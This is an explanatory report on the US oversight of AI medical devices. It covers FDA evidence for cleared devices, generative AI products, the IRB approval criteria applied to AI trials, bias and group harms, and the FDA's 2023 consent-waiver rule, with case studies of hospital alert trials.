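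The public often cannot see even the accuracy data. RAPS (2025) reported on a study of 903 AI devices, which found clinical performance studies for 505 of them (55.9 per cent) at the time of clearance. The American Hospital Association describes another study, in which 60 of 950 devices accounted for 182 recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled products lacked clinical validation. This pattern suggests that more testing might have caught some problems earlier, although devices with and without clinical validation may differ in other ways.

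### How many devices have researchers tested on patient outcomes?

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) tried to trace the public evidence for every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for device names together with terms such as "mortality". They also collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summaries and looked for publications from those trials.

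Only 34 of the 1,357 devices, or 2.5 per cent, could be linked to a registered trial. Twelve had posted results and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three of the 34 trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. In 28, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure, and in the remaining three it was a process measure such as workflow efficiency. Nine trials had fewer than 100 participants, and only nine reported any results by subgroup.

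The title overstates what the researchers could establish. Their method could miss trials that started after clearance or that the company left out of its FDA summary, and it would leave out trials that measured deaths as a secondary outcome. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed unregistered and unpublished studies and that they had no comparison group of devices without AI. They describe the 34 trials as prospective, but their table lists four as retrospective.

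Not every device needs a patient-outcome trial. About a quarter of the authorisations in Alshahrani's analysis were for imaging systems with AI, such as CT scanners and ultrasound machines, and few people would ask for a mortality trial of software that removes noise from a scan. Still, even if the true number of devices with patient-outcome trials were ten times the number reported, it would be only about 2 per cent of the total.

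Abulibdeh and colleagues propose a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, followed by a trial of at least 2,000 that measures patient outcomes. They acknowledge that developers may replace the software before a long trial ends. Such trials seem most justified for software that changes treatment, such as a sepsis alert, because its benefits depend on what clinicians do with the output.

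### Generative AI devices

Generative AI produces new text, speech or images, so a tester cannot check every possible output in advance. Digital Health Insights reported that the FDA has said methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit these devices. The agency has taken the subject to its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, which discussed the whole life cycle of generative AI devices in November 2024 and digital mental health devices in November 2025.

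In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate generative AI devices. The agency suggested judging risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. It also proposed testing the devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors, first on standard test cases and then through a "clinical confirmation" that they work as intended. The confirmation could include prospective studies or having clinicians judge the outputs, according to FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*, but the FDA did not specify sample sizes.

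Many of these products use a general-purpose model from another company. The device maker would have to evaluate the finished device, and the model's developer could voluntarily file technical information with the FDA for device makers to cite. The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is marketed if the device is monitored more closely afterwards.

None of this is policy yet. The comment period closed on 19 October, and formal guidance could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). For now, a sponsor planning a significant-risk trial of a generative chatbot files the same kind of IDE application as the sponsor of a pacemaker trial.

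The FDA has cleared at least one device that uses a large language model, UpDoc, which is software that helps adults manage their insulin. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025, but the company did not announce the clearance until 25 June 2026, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). Before that announcement, on 10 June 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the agency did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. It noted that in March the FDA had given a *breakthrough designation* to a patient-facing application from RecovryAI. That status brings closer contact with the agency and faster review, but it does not allow the company to sell the product.

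UpDoc's maker describes it as the first medical device software with patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* notes that the FDA cleared it as a drug dose calculator, an established type of device. The clearance shows that a product with a language model can reach the market by comparison with older software, but it reveals much less about what evidence the FDA would want for a model that chooses the treatment itself.

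The FDA also runs a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts some digital health products from premarket authorisation so that their makers can sell them while collecting real-world data. The data will eventually support a 510(k) or De Novo application, according to Innolitics. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

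Collecting data on patients to support an FDA application looks a lot like a clinical investigation, even if the patients are also customers. The rules on consent and IRB review may still apply, as with enforcement discretion for low-risk software. A clinic that takes part should therefore ask the company which requirements the FDA has agreed not to enforce.

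## What an IRB examines and what it may not weigh

An IRB that reviews an AI trial under the usual rules can approve it only after finding that it meets every criterion on a fixed list, whether or not the FDA also reviews the trial. The FDA's list is at 21 CFR 56.111 (eCFR, *IRB Functions and Operations*), and the Common Rule's is at 45 CFR 46.111 (eCFR, *Criteria for IRB approval of research*). The two lists are nearly identical and neither mentions software, so a board has to work out what it needs to know about a model to make each finding.

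An IRB may require changes to a study, and it may observe the research or have someone else observe it. If it rejects the study, it must give the investigator written reasons and a chance to respond.

### The criteria one by one

The first criterion is that the study minimises risks to participants. Its procedures must be consistent with sound research design and must not expose people to risk unnecessarily. The board therefore needs to know how the developers have tested the model and whether a safer study could answer the same question. If a hospital wants to know how often its sepsis model misses cases, it can run the model in the background for a month, hide the alerts from staff, and compare the alerts with what happened to the patients. Showing staff the alerts would add risk without improving the answer. The hospital would have to show them, however, to find out whether they lead to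 earlier treatment.

Where appropriate, researchers should also use procedures that patients are already having. For example, they can use a model that reads scans doctors have already ordered. If the model needs an extra CT scan for every participant, the researchers need to justify the added radiation.

Boards disagree about how closely to examine the science. According to OHRP's workshop summary *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024), the UC San Diego research administrator Eric Mah said that some boards believe they should make each study as good as possible, while others consider that overreach. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, a critique of the IRB system, is closer to the second view and describes study design as typically outside a board's purview.

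The criterion's wording supports a middle position. A board need not perfect a study, but participants take the risk for nothing if the design is too weak to answer the question or if clinicians ignore the software. Michael Pencina, Duke Health's chief data scientist, told the workshop about an algorithm that nurses refused to use because it did not match their experience. The developers later rebuilt it with the nurses' help. A trial of the first version would have shown little about whether its predictions could help patients.

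The risks must also be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge. The board should count only the risks and benefits of the research, not those of care that patients would receive anyway, so it needs to compare the model with usual care. Suppose the earlier sepsis alert, which misses four patients in 20, replaces a hospital's existing checks. If those checks also miss four, the study may add little risk, although the model could miss different patients. If they miss only one, the study endangers three more patients in every 20.

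The error rates should come from patients like those in the trial, because accuracy can fall when a model moves to a new hospital. Pencina cited a 2021 study which found that a sepsis model widely adopted by hospitals performed poorly.

The selection of participants must also be equitable. A chatbot that works only in English excludes some patients, and an app that needs a recent phone excludes others, though less visibly. The board also needs to know whose data the developers used to train and test the model, but the investigators may not know. SACHRP pointed out that in most AI research, assembling the dataset is separate from the study, which makes the data's limits easier to overlook.

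Investigators must seek and document informed consent to the extent the rules require. To judge the consent form, the board needs to know how the model could affect participants' care. Under the FDA's rules, the board can require more information than the regulations list if the addition would meaningfully add to participants' protection.

Where appropriate, the research plan must provide for monitoring the data to keep participants safe, so the board needs to know how the model's failures would be detected. False alarms are fairly easy to count, but a patient whose disease the model missed looks healthy until the disease becomes apparent. If the plan relies on clinicians to report problems, the worst errors may therefore go unnoticed. The board can ask researchers to follow up a sample of the patients whom the model classified as healthy.

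The study also needs adequate protection for privacy and confidentiality, where appropriate. The board should find out which data leave the hospital, whether the software company keeps them, and whether it may use them to train other models. Benjamin Silverman, the senior IRB chair at the hospital system Mass General Brigham, told the workshop that boards normally want researchers to use as little data as possible, a safeguard that fits AI badly because developers want as much data as they can get.

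Finally, a study needs additional safeguards if some participants are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence. The FDA's examples of such participants include pregnant women, but the Common Rule's do not. A shortage of test data on pregnant patients is a separate problem, which a board can address under the first two criteria. Undue influence is a more direct concern with a chatbot, which might persuade a depressed participant to stay in the study.

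Boards do not always discuss every criterion. *Reimagining Human Research Protections* describes a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 protocol reviews by 20 IRB panels at ten large medical institutions. The panels requested changes to the consent form in 88 per cent of reviews, but half of the reviews did not compare risks and benefits. For studies above minimal risk, 21 per cent of reviews did not address how to reduce the risk. When protocols excluded groups of people without explaining why, the panels did not discuss the exclusion in 60 per cent of cases. Members may have considered some of these points privately, and the study was not about AI. But the criteria that the panels did not always discuss are the ones that depend most on a model's accuracy.

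### How the FDA's review differs

When a device study needs an IDE, the FDA and the IRB both consider whether the science is sound, whether the consent is adequate and whether the benefits justify the risks, but they work from different information.

| Matter | FDA | IRB |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the model | The sponsor's report of all earlier testing, including bad results | What the investigator and sponsor submit, which may be only a protocol and a summary |
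| Scientific standard | The study asks a reasonable question and collects relevant data | The design is sound and does not expose people to unnecessary risk |
| Knowledge of the clinic | Mostly what the sponsor reports | Members may know the patients, staff and equipment |
| Getting more information | Can ask for it, and refuse the study if the sponsor does not respond | Can withhold approval until it has enough to make each finding |

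The IRB rules do not give a board access to the FDA's confidential file on a device or guarantee that the board will receive an independent assessment of the model. According to eCFR, the Common Rule requires boards to keep copies of "scientific evaluations, if any" that accompany a proposal, so a proposal may arrive without an evaluation.

The IRB's advantage over the FDA is local knowledge. Its members may know that the clinic's cameras are much older than those that produced the training images, or that no dermatologist works on Fridays. This advantage shrinks when one board reviews a trial for twenty hospitals, especially if it is a commercial board in another state. In that case, perhaps neither the board nor the FDA knows how the model will fit into a particular clinic, and the hospital's officials have to decide whether to refuse the study.

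Neither the FDA nor an IRB can safely assume that the other has checked the model. The FDA cannot refuse a study just because it is too weak to support marketing, and it receives no application for a nonsignificant-risk study. The regulations also require the IRB itself to determine that a study meets each criterion, so a board cannot simply cite the FDA's approval. The FDA, in turn, cannot tell from certification of IRB approval how carefully the board examined the software.

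Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told OHRP's workshop that the FDA still had to figure out how to evaluate tools such as generative AI, and asked how IRBs could be expected to manage if the regulator did not know. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper suggests that the agency is still working on the problem.

A board without technical members can still ask for evidence. Reid Blackman, an ethics consultant, suggested at the workshop that boards ask questions as simple as "Did you check this?" Gerke proposed that labels for AI devices identify the model and state its intended use, performance, limitations and the data behind it. An IRB could ask a sponsor for the same information. If the sponsor refuses because the results are confidential, the board can offer to keep them confidential, and it can reject the study if it still lacks enough information.

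### The instruction on long-range effects

When an IRB weighs risks, it should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Both sets of rules give effects on public policy as an example. Suppose a trial tests whether software reads mammograms as accurately as radiologists do. If it does, hospitals might employ fewer radiologists, and some towns might lose their only one. The board should not count these possible effects against the trial.

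SACHRP argued in October 2022 that this instruction leaves out the most important harms of AI research. The committee expected most IRBs to read it as preventing them from protecting groups against profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias. Pencina gave the workshop an example of such bias, an algorithm that used patients' health costs to estimate their health needs. Black patients had generated lower costs than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm wrongly rated them as healthier. Researchers could develop such an algorithm from old records without affecting the care of anyone in them. The harm would come later, when hospitals used the algorithm to make decisions about other patients.

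SACHRP also objected that the rules treat risks and benefits differently. A board may count the importance of the knowledge a study produces, which can benefit everyone, but not the risk that applying that knowledge will harm people outside the study. In the mammogram trial, the board may count the future patients the trial might save but not those it might harm. The committee thought AI research gained from this discrepancy because its most important harms fall on groups.

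Seven months earlier, the same committee had recommended a narrower reading of the instruction. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) advised boards to consider direct harms to people outside a study, but only when the risks were more than minimal, and to leave out speculative harms. In one of its examples, a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenagers with criminal records could stigmatise their families, and a board may try to prevent this through changes to the design or to how researchers publish the results. Officials might also respond to the results by putting such families under surveillance, but the board should not consider that risk because it depends on later decisions.

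Some AI trials pose direct risks of this kind. If software moves participants up the queue for a specialist, patients outside the study may wait longer. But a model's effects after the trial depend on who buys it and how they use it. Even under SACHRP's narrower reading of the instruction, a board would therefore have to ignore much of the bias that worried the committee in October.

### Should IRBs judge social policy?

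The main reply to SACHRP is that IRBs lack the mandate and the competence to judge social policy. Pencina argued that a board's authority must be understood in terms of risks and benefits to individuals. Mah warned of "mission creep" for already overburdened boards and said that the IRB system was not designed to solve problems that the AI community had not solved. A board that could weigh effects on policy might also block a study because board members disliked its possible findings.

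The argument about competence seems strong. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers*, an article on health data and tissue research, points out that nobody can fully evaluate a project's impact before it has results. Few researchers could make a rigorous forecast, and an IRB might be unable to evaluate one or reluctant to challenge an established scientist.

*The Need for IRB Leadership to Address the New Ethical Challenges* nonetheless urges boards to assess the societal impact of portable MRI scanners that use AI. Bioethics Today's *Looking Beyond the IRB* warns that alternatives such as new oversight bodies can communicate poorly and apply rules inconsistently. Warning participants about group harms is also difficult, because researchers must first identify the right group and may use a social category that poorly matches the people at risk.

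Carolyn Chapman and her co-authors asked in a bioethics journal whether the Common Rule needed revision to address group harms, and received 15 commentaries. One of them, *Beyond Individual Responsibility* (2025), called for structural solutions. The title of their reply, *Wanted, but Elusive* (Chapman 2025), describes the debate fairly well.

SACHRP accepted part of the objection. It wrote that many of the harms extend well beyond any single institution and that the federal government could address them better. It recommended that HHS consider the benefits and risks to affected groups when deciding which AI projects to fund. A funding agency seems better placed than an IRB to weigh these, since it can compare many projects and consult the people affected. But funding decisions would not cover privately funded research.

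The objection is much weaker when a model works badly for some of the people in the trial. Poor accuracy is then a risk to participants, and a board can assess it from test results without predicting effects on society. The two problems are easy to confuse because people call both "bias". Silverman told the workshop that biased data generally affect future subjects, not the people who supplied the data, and that the regulations tell IRBs not to consider future risks. That is a fair description of a study that only builds a model, but once researchers use the model on patients in a trial, those patients are participants and the risk to them counts. CenterWatch, a clinical-research publication, likewise includes harm related to a model's validity and bias in an IRB's risk analysis.

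### Example: software that misses more cancers in dark skin

Suppose a company has developed software that looks for cancer in photographs of skin lesions. The figures here are invented. The company tested the software on 200 cancers, 20 of them in patients with dark skin. The software missed five of those 20 and 11 of the other 180, so its sensitivity, the share of cancers it detected, was 92 per cent overall but only 75 per cent in patients with dark skin. The overall figure looks good because nine in ten of the cancers were in patients with lighter skin. With only 20 cases, the true sensitivity for dark skin could plausibly be anywhere from about 51 to 91 per cent.

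The company now wants to test the software in family doctors' clinics. Doctors would refer patients to a dermatologist if the software flagged a lesion, and send the others home. A participant with dark skin who had cancer would have a one-in-four chance of being sent home without a referral, compared with about one in 16 for other participants with cancer.

The board should first ask what share of cancers family doctors detect in patients with dark skin without the software. If the doctors detect 90 per cent, relying on the software would make those participants worse off, but if they detect only 60 per cent, it could help those participants even though it works better for everyone else. At the workshop, Blackman asked whether the groups that benefit most from an AI product should be denied a life-saving advance because others benefit less. The criterion on risks and benefits does not require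 equal accuracy, so a board could approve a trial that seemed likely to help both groups by different amounts.

The table shows what the board could require if the software appeared to be worse than the doctors for patients with dark skin.

| Criterion | What the board could require |
|---|---|
| Minimising risk | A dermatologist examines every participant with dark skin, whatever the software's result |
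| Reasonable risk | Results by skin tone for both the software and the doctors, and evidence that the safeguards make up for the difference |
| Fair selection | A reason for any exclusion, and recruitment at clinics that serve more patients with dark skin |
| Consent | A plain statement that the software missed more cancers in dark skin during testing |
| Monitoring | Follow-up of patients sent home, a count of missed cancers by skin tone, and a limit at which the trial pauses |
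| Privacy | Photographs cropped to leave out faces and tattoos, and limits on how the company may reuse them |
| Vulnerable participants | Free dermatology visits, so that people who cannot pay do not have to rely on the software alone |

The company might instead offer to exclude patients with dark skin. That would protect them during the trial, but the trial would produce no evidence about how well the software works for them. Excluding them would also make the balance of risks look better, because no participant would face the 75 per cent sensitivity. If clinics later used the software on everyone, the harm to patients with dark skin would be a long-range effect that the board should not have counted. The board's best ground for objecting would be the criterion on fair selection. It could also give less weight to the knowledge gained, since the results would not apply to all the patients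 the company hoped to serve.

A trial that includes patients with dark skin may still have too few cancers among them to show how well the software works for that group. Measuring its sensitivity for them to within about ten percentage points would require roughly 72 cancers. If one in 50 of these patients had cancer, the company would have to enrol about 3,600 of them. A board cannot reasonably demand that of a small trial, but it could ask the company to test the software on more stored photographs first, which would not put anyone's health at risk.

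Some members might still worry that the software will widen the gap in cancer survival once clinics nationwide adopt it. The board should not reject the trial for that reason, but it can record the 75 per cent figure in its minutes and its letter to the investigator. Kevin McKee, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, argued at the workshop that recording such limitations helps transparency and accountability even if an IRB is not responsible for solving them.

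## Informed consent and its waiver when an algorithm shapes care

An IRB often has to work out whose consent an AI trial needs before it can judge the consent arrangements, because the people who see the software's output are often not the people whose care it changes.

### Patients, clinicians or both

Suppose a hospital runs a trial of software that alerts nurses when it predicts that a patient is about to deteriorate. The patient never sees the alert and may not know the software exists, but is still a subject of the trial. FDA regulations define a human subject as someone who takes part in research "either as a recipient of the test article or as a control". The software analyzes the patient's measurements to change the patient's care, so the patient is effectively a recipient. Patients on a ward without the alert are controls.

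The nurses may be subjects too. Under the Common Rule, researchers who change what nurses see on their screens and record how each nurse responds are intervening with the nurses and collecting information about them. Nurses face different risks from patients. For example, a log of ignored alerts could reach a nurse's manager. The FDA's definition of a subject fits nurses less well, because they operate the software rather than receive care from it.

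IRBs have handled consent in different ways when software shapes care. In *Clinical decision support for high-cost imaging*, a trial of non-AI software at the health system Aurora, the IRB treated both clinicians and patients as subjects. Clinicians learned of the study by email and had three weeks to opt out, while the IRB waived consent for patients. *Oncologist phenotypes and associations with response to a machine learning-based intervention* analysed a University of Pennsylvania trial in which a model prompted 42 oncologists, who cared for 14,607 patients, to discuss patients' wishes for future care, and these discussions quadrupled. The IRB waived consent because it considered the study an evaluation of a health-system initiative that posed minimal risk to oncologists and patients.

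An Indiana University trial requires consent from emergency-department clinicians who use a tool that predicts patients' social needs, such as housing. Yet the main risks listed in its protocol, *Effectiveness of a clinical decision support system with prediction modeling*, are all to patients: a loss of confidentiality, distress from an unnecessary conversation, and extra screening after a false positive. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* describes a University of Wisconsin study of software that drafts notes from clinicians' conversations with patients. Clinicians consented to the research, and patients consented to the software during routine care. Researchers probably ask clinicians more often than patients partly because clinicians are easier to reach, which is a poor reason if patients bear most of the risk.

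Consent is harder to arrange when researchers randomise whole wards or clinics. They often have a good scientific reason, since a nurse who learns from an alert about one patient may start watching other patients differently. But a patient who arrives on a ward that uses the alerts is already in that group of the trial. The patient could refuse to let researchers use their records, and the hospital might be able to hide that patient's score, but it could not undo what the nurses have learned. A nurse who objects might have to ignore a screen that every colleague uses, or change wards.

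The hospital's agreement to run the trial does not replace any subject's consent. Neither set of federal rules exempts ward-randomised trials from the consent requirement, so researchers who do not plan to ask every subject need the IRB to waive it.

### What a consent form has to explain

21 CFR 50.25 lists the FDA's elements of informed consent, and the Common Rule's list is similar. Investigators must tell participants, among other things, that the study is research, what will happen to them, the foreseeable risks, the alternatives, to what extent their records will be kept confidential, and that they may leave the study. Several of these elements are hard to explain in a consent form when a trial uses AI.

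To understand the procedure, a patient needs to know what information the software uses, who sees its output, and whether anyone checks that output before acting on it. The phrase "AI will assist your doctor" conveys almost none of this. Patients may care a great deal whether the software can order a drug by itself, but few need to know how a neural network works.

The consent form should describe the software's risks specifically, because "the software may make mistakes" is true of all software. The form for the sepsis alert discussed earlier could say that in testing the software missed four of every 20 patients with sepsis, and that about six in seven alerts were false. It should also give the figures for usual care if the hospital has them. If nobody has tested the software on patients like those in the trial, the form should say so.

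The alternatives to taking part depend on the trial. Someone who declines to use a chatbot for depression can see a therapist or take medication, but someone who declines a ward alert may not be able to move to a ward without one. If the hospital also uses other AI outside the trial, refusing to take part would not mean getting care without AI, though patients could easily assume that it would.

Those who see participants' data may include the software company, a cloud provider and another company whose language model the product uses. The FDA may also inspect the records. Participants should learn separately whether a company may use their data to run the trial and whether it may keep the data to build other products, since someone could reasonably accept the first and refuse the second.

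*Leaving the study.* A participant can withdraw from further use of the software, but withdrawing data is harder. FDA policy is that data collected before a participant leaves a trial stay in the trial's records, because removing them could bias the results. If the developer has also trained a model on the data, deleting the original file does not remove what the model learned from it. Retraining without that person's data would, but it may be expensive, and other hospitals may already have copies of the old model. An honest form would give a date after which data may remain part of a trained model. (Different rules may apply if the developer trained the model on existing records before the trial.)

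The eCFR's *Informed Consent of Human Subjects* prohibits consent language that waives, or appears to waive, participants' legal rights or that releases the sponsor from liability for negligence. A commercial app's standard terms of use may contain such language. If participants must accept these terms to use the app in a trial, the IRB should read them as well as the consent form.

### The 2023 waiver rule

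Until recently, FDA regulations allowed research without consent only in narrow circumstances, mainly life-threatening emergencies, certain emergency research, and some military operations for which the president could waive consent. The Common Rule had allowed IRBs to waive consent for minimal-risk research since 1991. A minimal-risk device study could therefore qualify for a waiver under the Common Rule but not under FDA regulations.

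Congress gave the FDA the power to change this in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. In July 2017 the agency issued guidance saying that it did not intend to object if IRBs waived consent for certain minimal-risk studies. It published a binding rule, 21 CFR 50.22, on 21 December 2023, which took effect on 22 January 2024. An IRB may now waive consent entirely, or leave out or alter some of its elements, if it finds and documents that a study meets all five of these criteria:

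| Criterion | FDA rule | Common Rule | Question for a ward alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study involves no more than minimal risk | 50.22(a) | 46.116(f)(3)(i) | How might a missed case or false alarm change care? |
| Researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver or alteration | 50.22(b) | 46.116(f)(3)(ii) | Would asking patients spoil the comparison? |
| If the study uses identifiable information or specimens, it could not practicably use them in unidentifiable form | 50.22(c) | 46.116(f)(3)(iii) | Does the research team need names, or only the nurses? |
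| The waiver will not adversely affect subjects' rights and welfare | 50.22(d) | 46.116(f)(3)(iv) | Would these patients be likely to object? |
| Subjects or their representatives will get additional pertinent information afterwards, whenever appropriate | 50.22(e) | 46.116(f)(3)(v) | Should patients learn about the alert before they go home? |

The FDA's criteria for waiving consent match the Common Rule's almost word for word. The FDA first proposed only the four criteria that the Common Rule had used since 1991, then added a fifth, about identifiable information, after several commenters asked for it. The Common Rule had gained that criterion in its 2017 revision. An IRB reviewing a federally funded device trial can therefore use the same analysis for both rules. The remaining difference involves *broad consent*, which the Common Rule lets people give to future research on stored data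 and specimens. If someone has refused it, the Common Rule bars an IRB from waiving that person's consent to such research, but the FDA's rule does not. A waiver under either rule does not by itself settle whether HIPAA requires the patient's permission to use health records.

Whether a study qualifies for a waiver depends largely on the word "practicably." FDA explained that the study need not be impossible to conduct with consent, but that researchers should seek consent if they can do sound science using only people who agree. An investigator's reluctance to ask is not a valid reason for a waiver. The agency also endorsed advice from SACHRP that convenience, cost and speed are not enough by themselves. Valid reasons include bias in the results or a delay long enough to raise scientific or ethical concerns.

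Commenters asked FDA to name types of study that always qualify for a waiver of consent, and several suggested ward-randomised trials. FDA declined, but promised guidance with more detail on the kinds of study that may qualify. Its answers to comments mostly concern blood, tissue and medical records, so an IRB considering a live AI alert has to reason by analogy from those cases.

### Why an NSR finding is not enough

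A nonsignificant-risk (NSR) study can still exceed minimal risk, for example if an alert leads nurses to wake patients repeatedly for blood tests. Such a study would fail the first of the five criteria, all of which must be met for a waiver. One commenter warned the FDA that IRBs would confuse nonsignificant risk with minimal risk. The agency replied that IRBs should know the difference from its 2006 guidance.

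A significant-risk study will normally fail the first criterion. It could pass if the dangerous error were extremely rare, but that would be hard to show for a sepsis alert.

The exception for emergency research will seldom apply. It covers people in life-threatening situations whose condition prevents them from consenting, and only when researchers have no reasonable way to identify likely participants in advance. Many patients on an ordinary ward can be asked for consent, and the hospital knows who they are. The exception also requires that available treatments be unproven or unsatisfactory, that the research offer a prospect of direct benefit, and that researchers consult the community, announce the trial publicly and set up an independent committee to monitor the data. The trial also needs a separate IND or IDE.

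The risk classification therefore affects consent and trial design as well as whether the FDA receives an application. If the board decides that a ward alert poses significant risk, the hospital will probably have to seek consent from every patient or a representative, and may have to abandon the ward-randomised design. Sponsors of these trials have a strong reason to argue for a nonsignificant risk (NSR) classification, and boards that value the research may be tempted to agree.

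### A trial without consent in Virginia

One US trial that ran under a waiver of informed consent tested CoMET, software that estimates a patient's risk of sudden deterioration from heart tracings, breathing, laboratory results and nurses' measurements. *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan. The trial began in January 2021 and enrolled every patient admitted to an 85-bed heart floor at the University of Virginia Medical Center, an estimated 10,424 admissions over 20 months.

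The researchers randomised 14 groups of rooms, averaging six beds per group, and re-randomised them every two months. In the comparison half of the trial, patients received usual care and staff saw no score. In the other half, staff saw a score that updated every 15 minutes. If the score rose by two or more within three hours, the guidelines suggested that a nurse assess the patient and consider telling a doctor or nurse practitioner. The protocol did not require treatment. The main outcome was the number of hours in the first 21 days without an emergency such as cardiac arrest, unplanned intubation, emergency transfer to intensive care, or death.

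The display made no difference to that outcome. Among patients who had an emergency, those in rooms with the display had more emergency-free hours, but the difference was not statistically significant. The waiver had prevented patients' refusals from distorting the comparison, but clinicians' choices still distorted it. They moved 11 per cent of patients into or out of rooms with the display, which removed those patients from the analysis and weakened the randomisation.

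The IRB approved the trial in June 2020 and waived consent because the trial posed minimal risk. Keim-Malpass and colleagues do not report whether the software, CoMET, was cleared by the FDA, studied under an exemption or treated as a nonsignificant risk device. Because CoMET analyses heart tracings, it would probably count as a device under the FDA's criteria for decision-support software. The waiver came more than three years before the FDA's rule on consent waivers, so if the trial was a clinical investigation of a device, the waiver could have relied only on the 2017 guidance.

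It is debatable whether the trial posed only minimal risk. Patients in both groups kept their usual monitoring, and the score only drew attention to people who might need it, so the trial added little obvious danger. But the researchers hoped the display would prevent cardiac arrests and deaths, and software that can change care enough to prevent deaths might also cause some, for instance by drawing nurses away from a patient whose score is wrongly low. NEJM Journal Watch reported on a larger trial, covering 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, of a machine-learning warning system called CONCERN. In-hospital mortality was 0.55 per cent in units with the system and 0.95 per cent in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. A benefit that large is a reason to doubt that alerts are too weak to hurt anyone.

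When deciding whether to waive consent, IRBs usually look at what the alert recommends. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, an IRB waived consent for a four-hospital trial of AI prompts to prevent blood clots. The protocol, *AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Hospital-Acquired Venous Thromboembolism*, calls the trial minimal risk because preventive treatment is already standard care and the prompts concern only high-risk patients whose doctors see no reason against treatment. This argument is better than pointing out that a doctor makes the final decision, but it is weaker for a general warning such as CoMET's, which leaves the clinician to work out what is wrong.

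The two trials also differed in their safeguards. In the Virginia trial, a nine-member board monitored safety data and could stop the trial after an interim analysis. The Vanderbilt researchers convened no such board, citing the minimal risk. Coons, a medical journalist, described how researchers and their IRB reconsidered the matter after another trial of electronic alerts raised the possibility of harm. The IRB still thought such studies were important and infeasible with consent, but it now asked what monitoring would make them minimal risk. Monitoring cannot protect the first patients an alert harms, so it should support a minimal-risk finding, not replace it. But if patients cannot decide for themselves whether to accept an alert's risks, an independent monitor should at least track deaths during the trial.

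### Should researchers have to ask?

The scientific case for waivers is strongest when the patients a trial most needs to study are the least able to consent. Suppose a ward admits 1,000 patients and 50 of them deteriorate. If 90 percent of the other 950 agree to take part, but only 20 of the 50 are well enough to be asked and agree, the trial will have 875 participants but miss 30 of the 50 emergencies. Researchers would need to approach two and a half times as many patients to observe 50 emergencies, and the results still might not apply to people who were too ill to consent. Relatives can consent for some of these patients but may not arrive in time.

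Asking patients for consent can also change the care under study. A conversation about a blood-clot trial may remind the doctor to prescribe the preventive drug, whether or not the software is used. The Vanderbilt protocol cites this kind of bias and the impracticability of seeking consent from every patient at four hospitals as reasons to waive consent.

Workload is a less convincing reason to waive consent when a trial covers a single floor. The Virginia trial expected about 17 admissions a day. At 20 minutes each, the consent conversations would take nearly six hours, which is a lot of work but not unreasonable for a trial whose research coordinators already joined ward rounds. The burden would be far heavier for a trial with 60,000 admissions. Since cost alone is not a sufficient reason, an IRB should ask researchers to show how consent would damage the science before it accepts that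 they could not manage the conversations.

Critics of waivers argue that patients lose a choice many of them would want. Commenters told the FDA that people enrolled without consent cannot object, withdraw, or find out who is using their records. One cited a review of participation and refusal rates in earlier research, which concluded that many people, if asked, would probably not want to be in a study that had waived consent. The FDA agreed that IRBs should consider whether patients would be likely to object, but refused to make researchers prove that most would accept, because decisions to take part also depend on how researchers recruit, how well people understand health information, and whether they trust the hospital.

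There is little recent evidence about AI trials specifically. *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*, published in 2025, reports a 29-question survey offered to patients at one breast-screening clinic between February and August 2023. Such a survey can inform an IRB about attitudes to AI in ordinary screening, but a patient who accepts AI there may still object to being entered into an experiment without being asked. The survey had a waiver of consent, but patients could refuse to fill it in, whereas patients in a ward-randomised trial have no chance to refuse unless someone tells them about it.

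An IRB can reduce this loss without requiring full consent. It could ask for posters on the ward, a paragraph in the admission papers, or a way for patients to keep their records out of the analysis. If many patients opted out, the bias would return, so researchers should report how many did. Informing patients after discharge would avoid influencing care during the trial, but would be too late for anyone who wanted to refuse. FDA declined to require notices for every study with a waiver. It also rejected a proposal that researchers write an "as if" consent form that no patient would sign, seeing no clear benefit in it. Such a form may be useful in AI studies, because a team that tries to explain its software in plain language may discover that it does not know what the software does or how often it is wrong.

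Another commenter wanted a national registry to track people who had been in several minimal-risk studies. The FDA refused, partly because the registry would create its own privacy risks. The commenter's concern about repeated enrollment is reasonable for hospitals that test many alerts at once, since a patient could be in three trials without knowing about any of them. A hospital could address much of this concern by keeping a list of trials by ward, without patients' names, and having the IRB check it before granting another waiver.

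## Algorithms that select patients, set doses or measure outcomes in drug trials

A trial of an experimental drug normally runs under an investigational new drug application (IND), even if an algorithm decides who gets the drug. The FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research reviews most INDs, and its biologics centre reviews those for products such as vaccines. A third centre, the Center for Devices and Radiological Health, handles most medical devices. An IND does not cover an unapproved device used in the same trial. If the algorithm is an investigational device, it needs its own risk determination, and the trial may need an investigational device exemption (IDE) as well as an IND.

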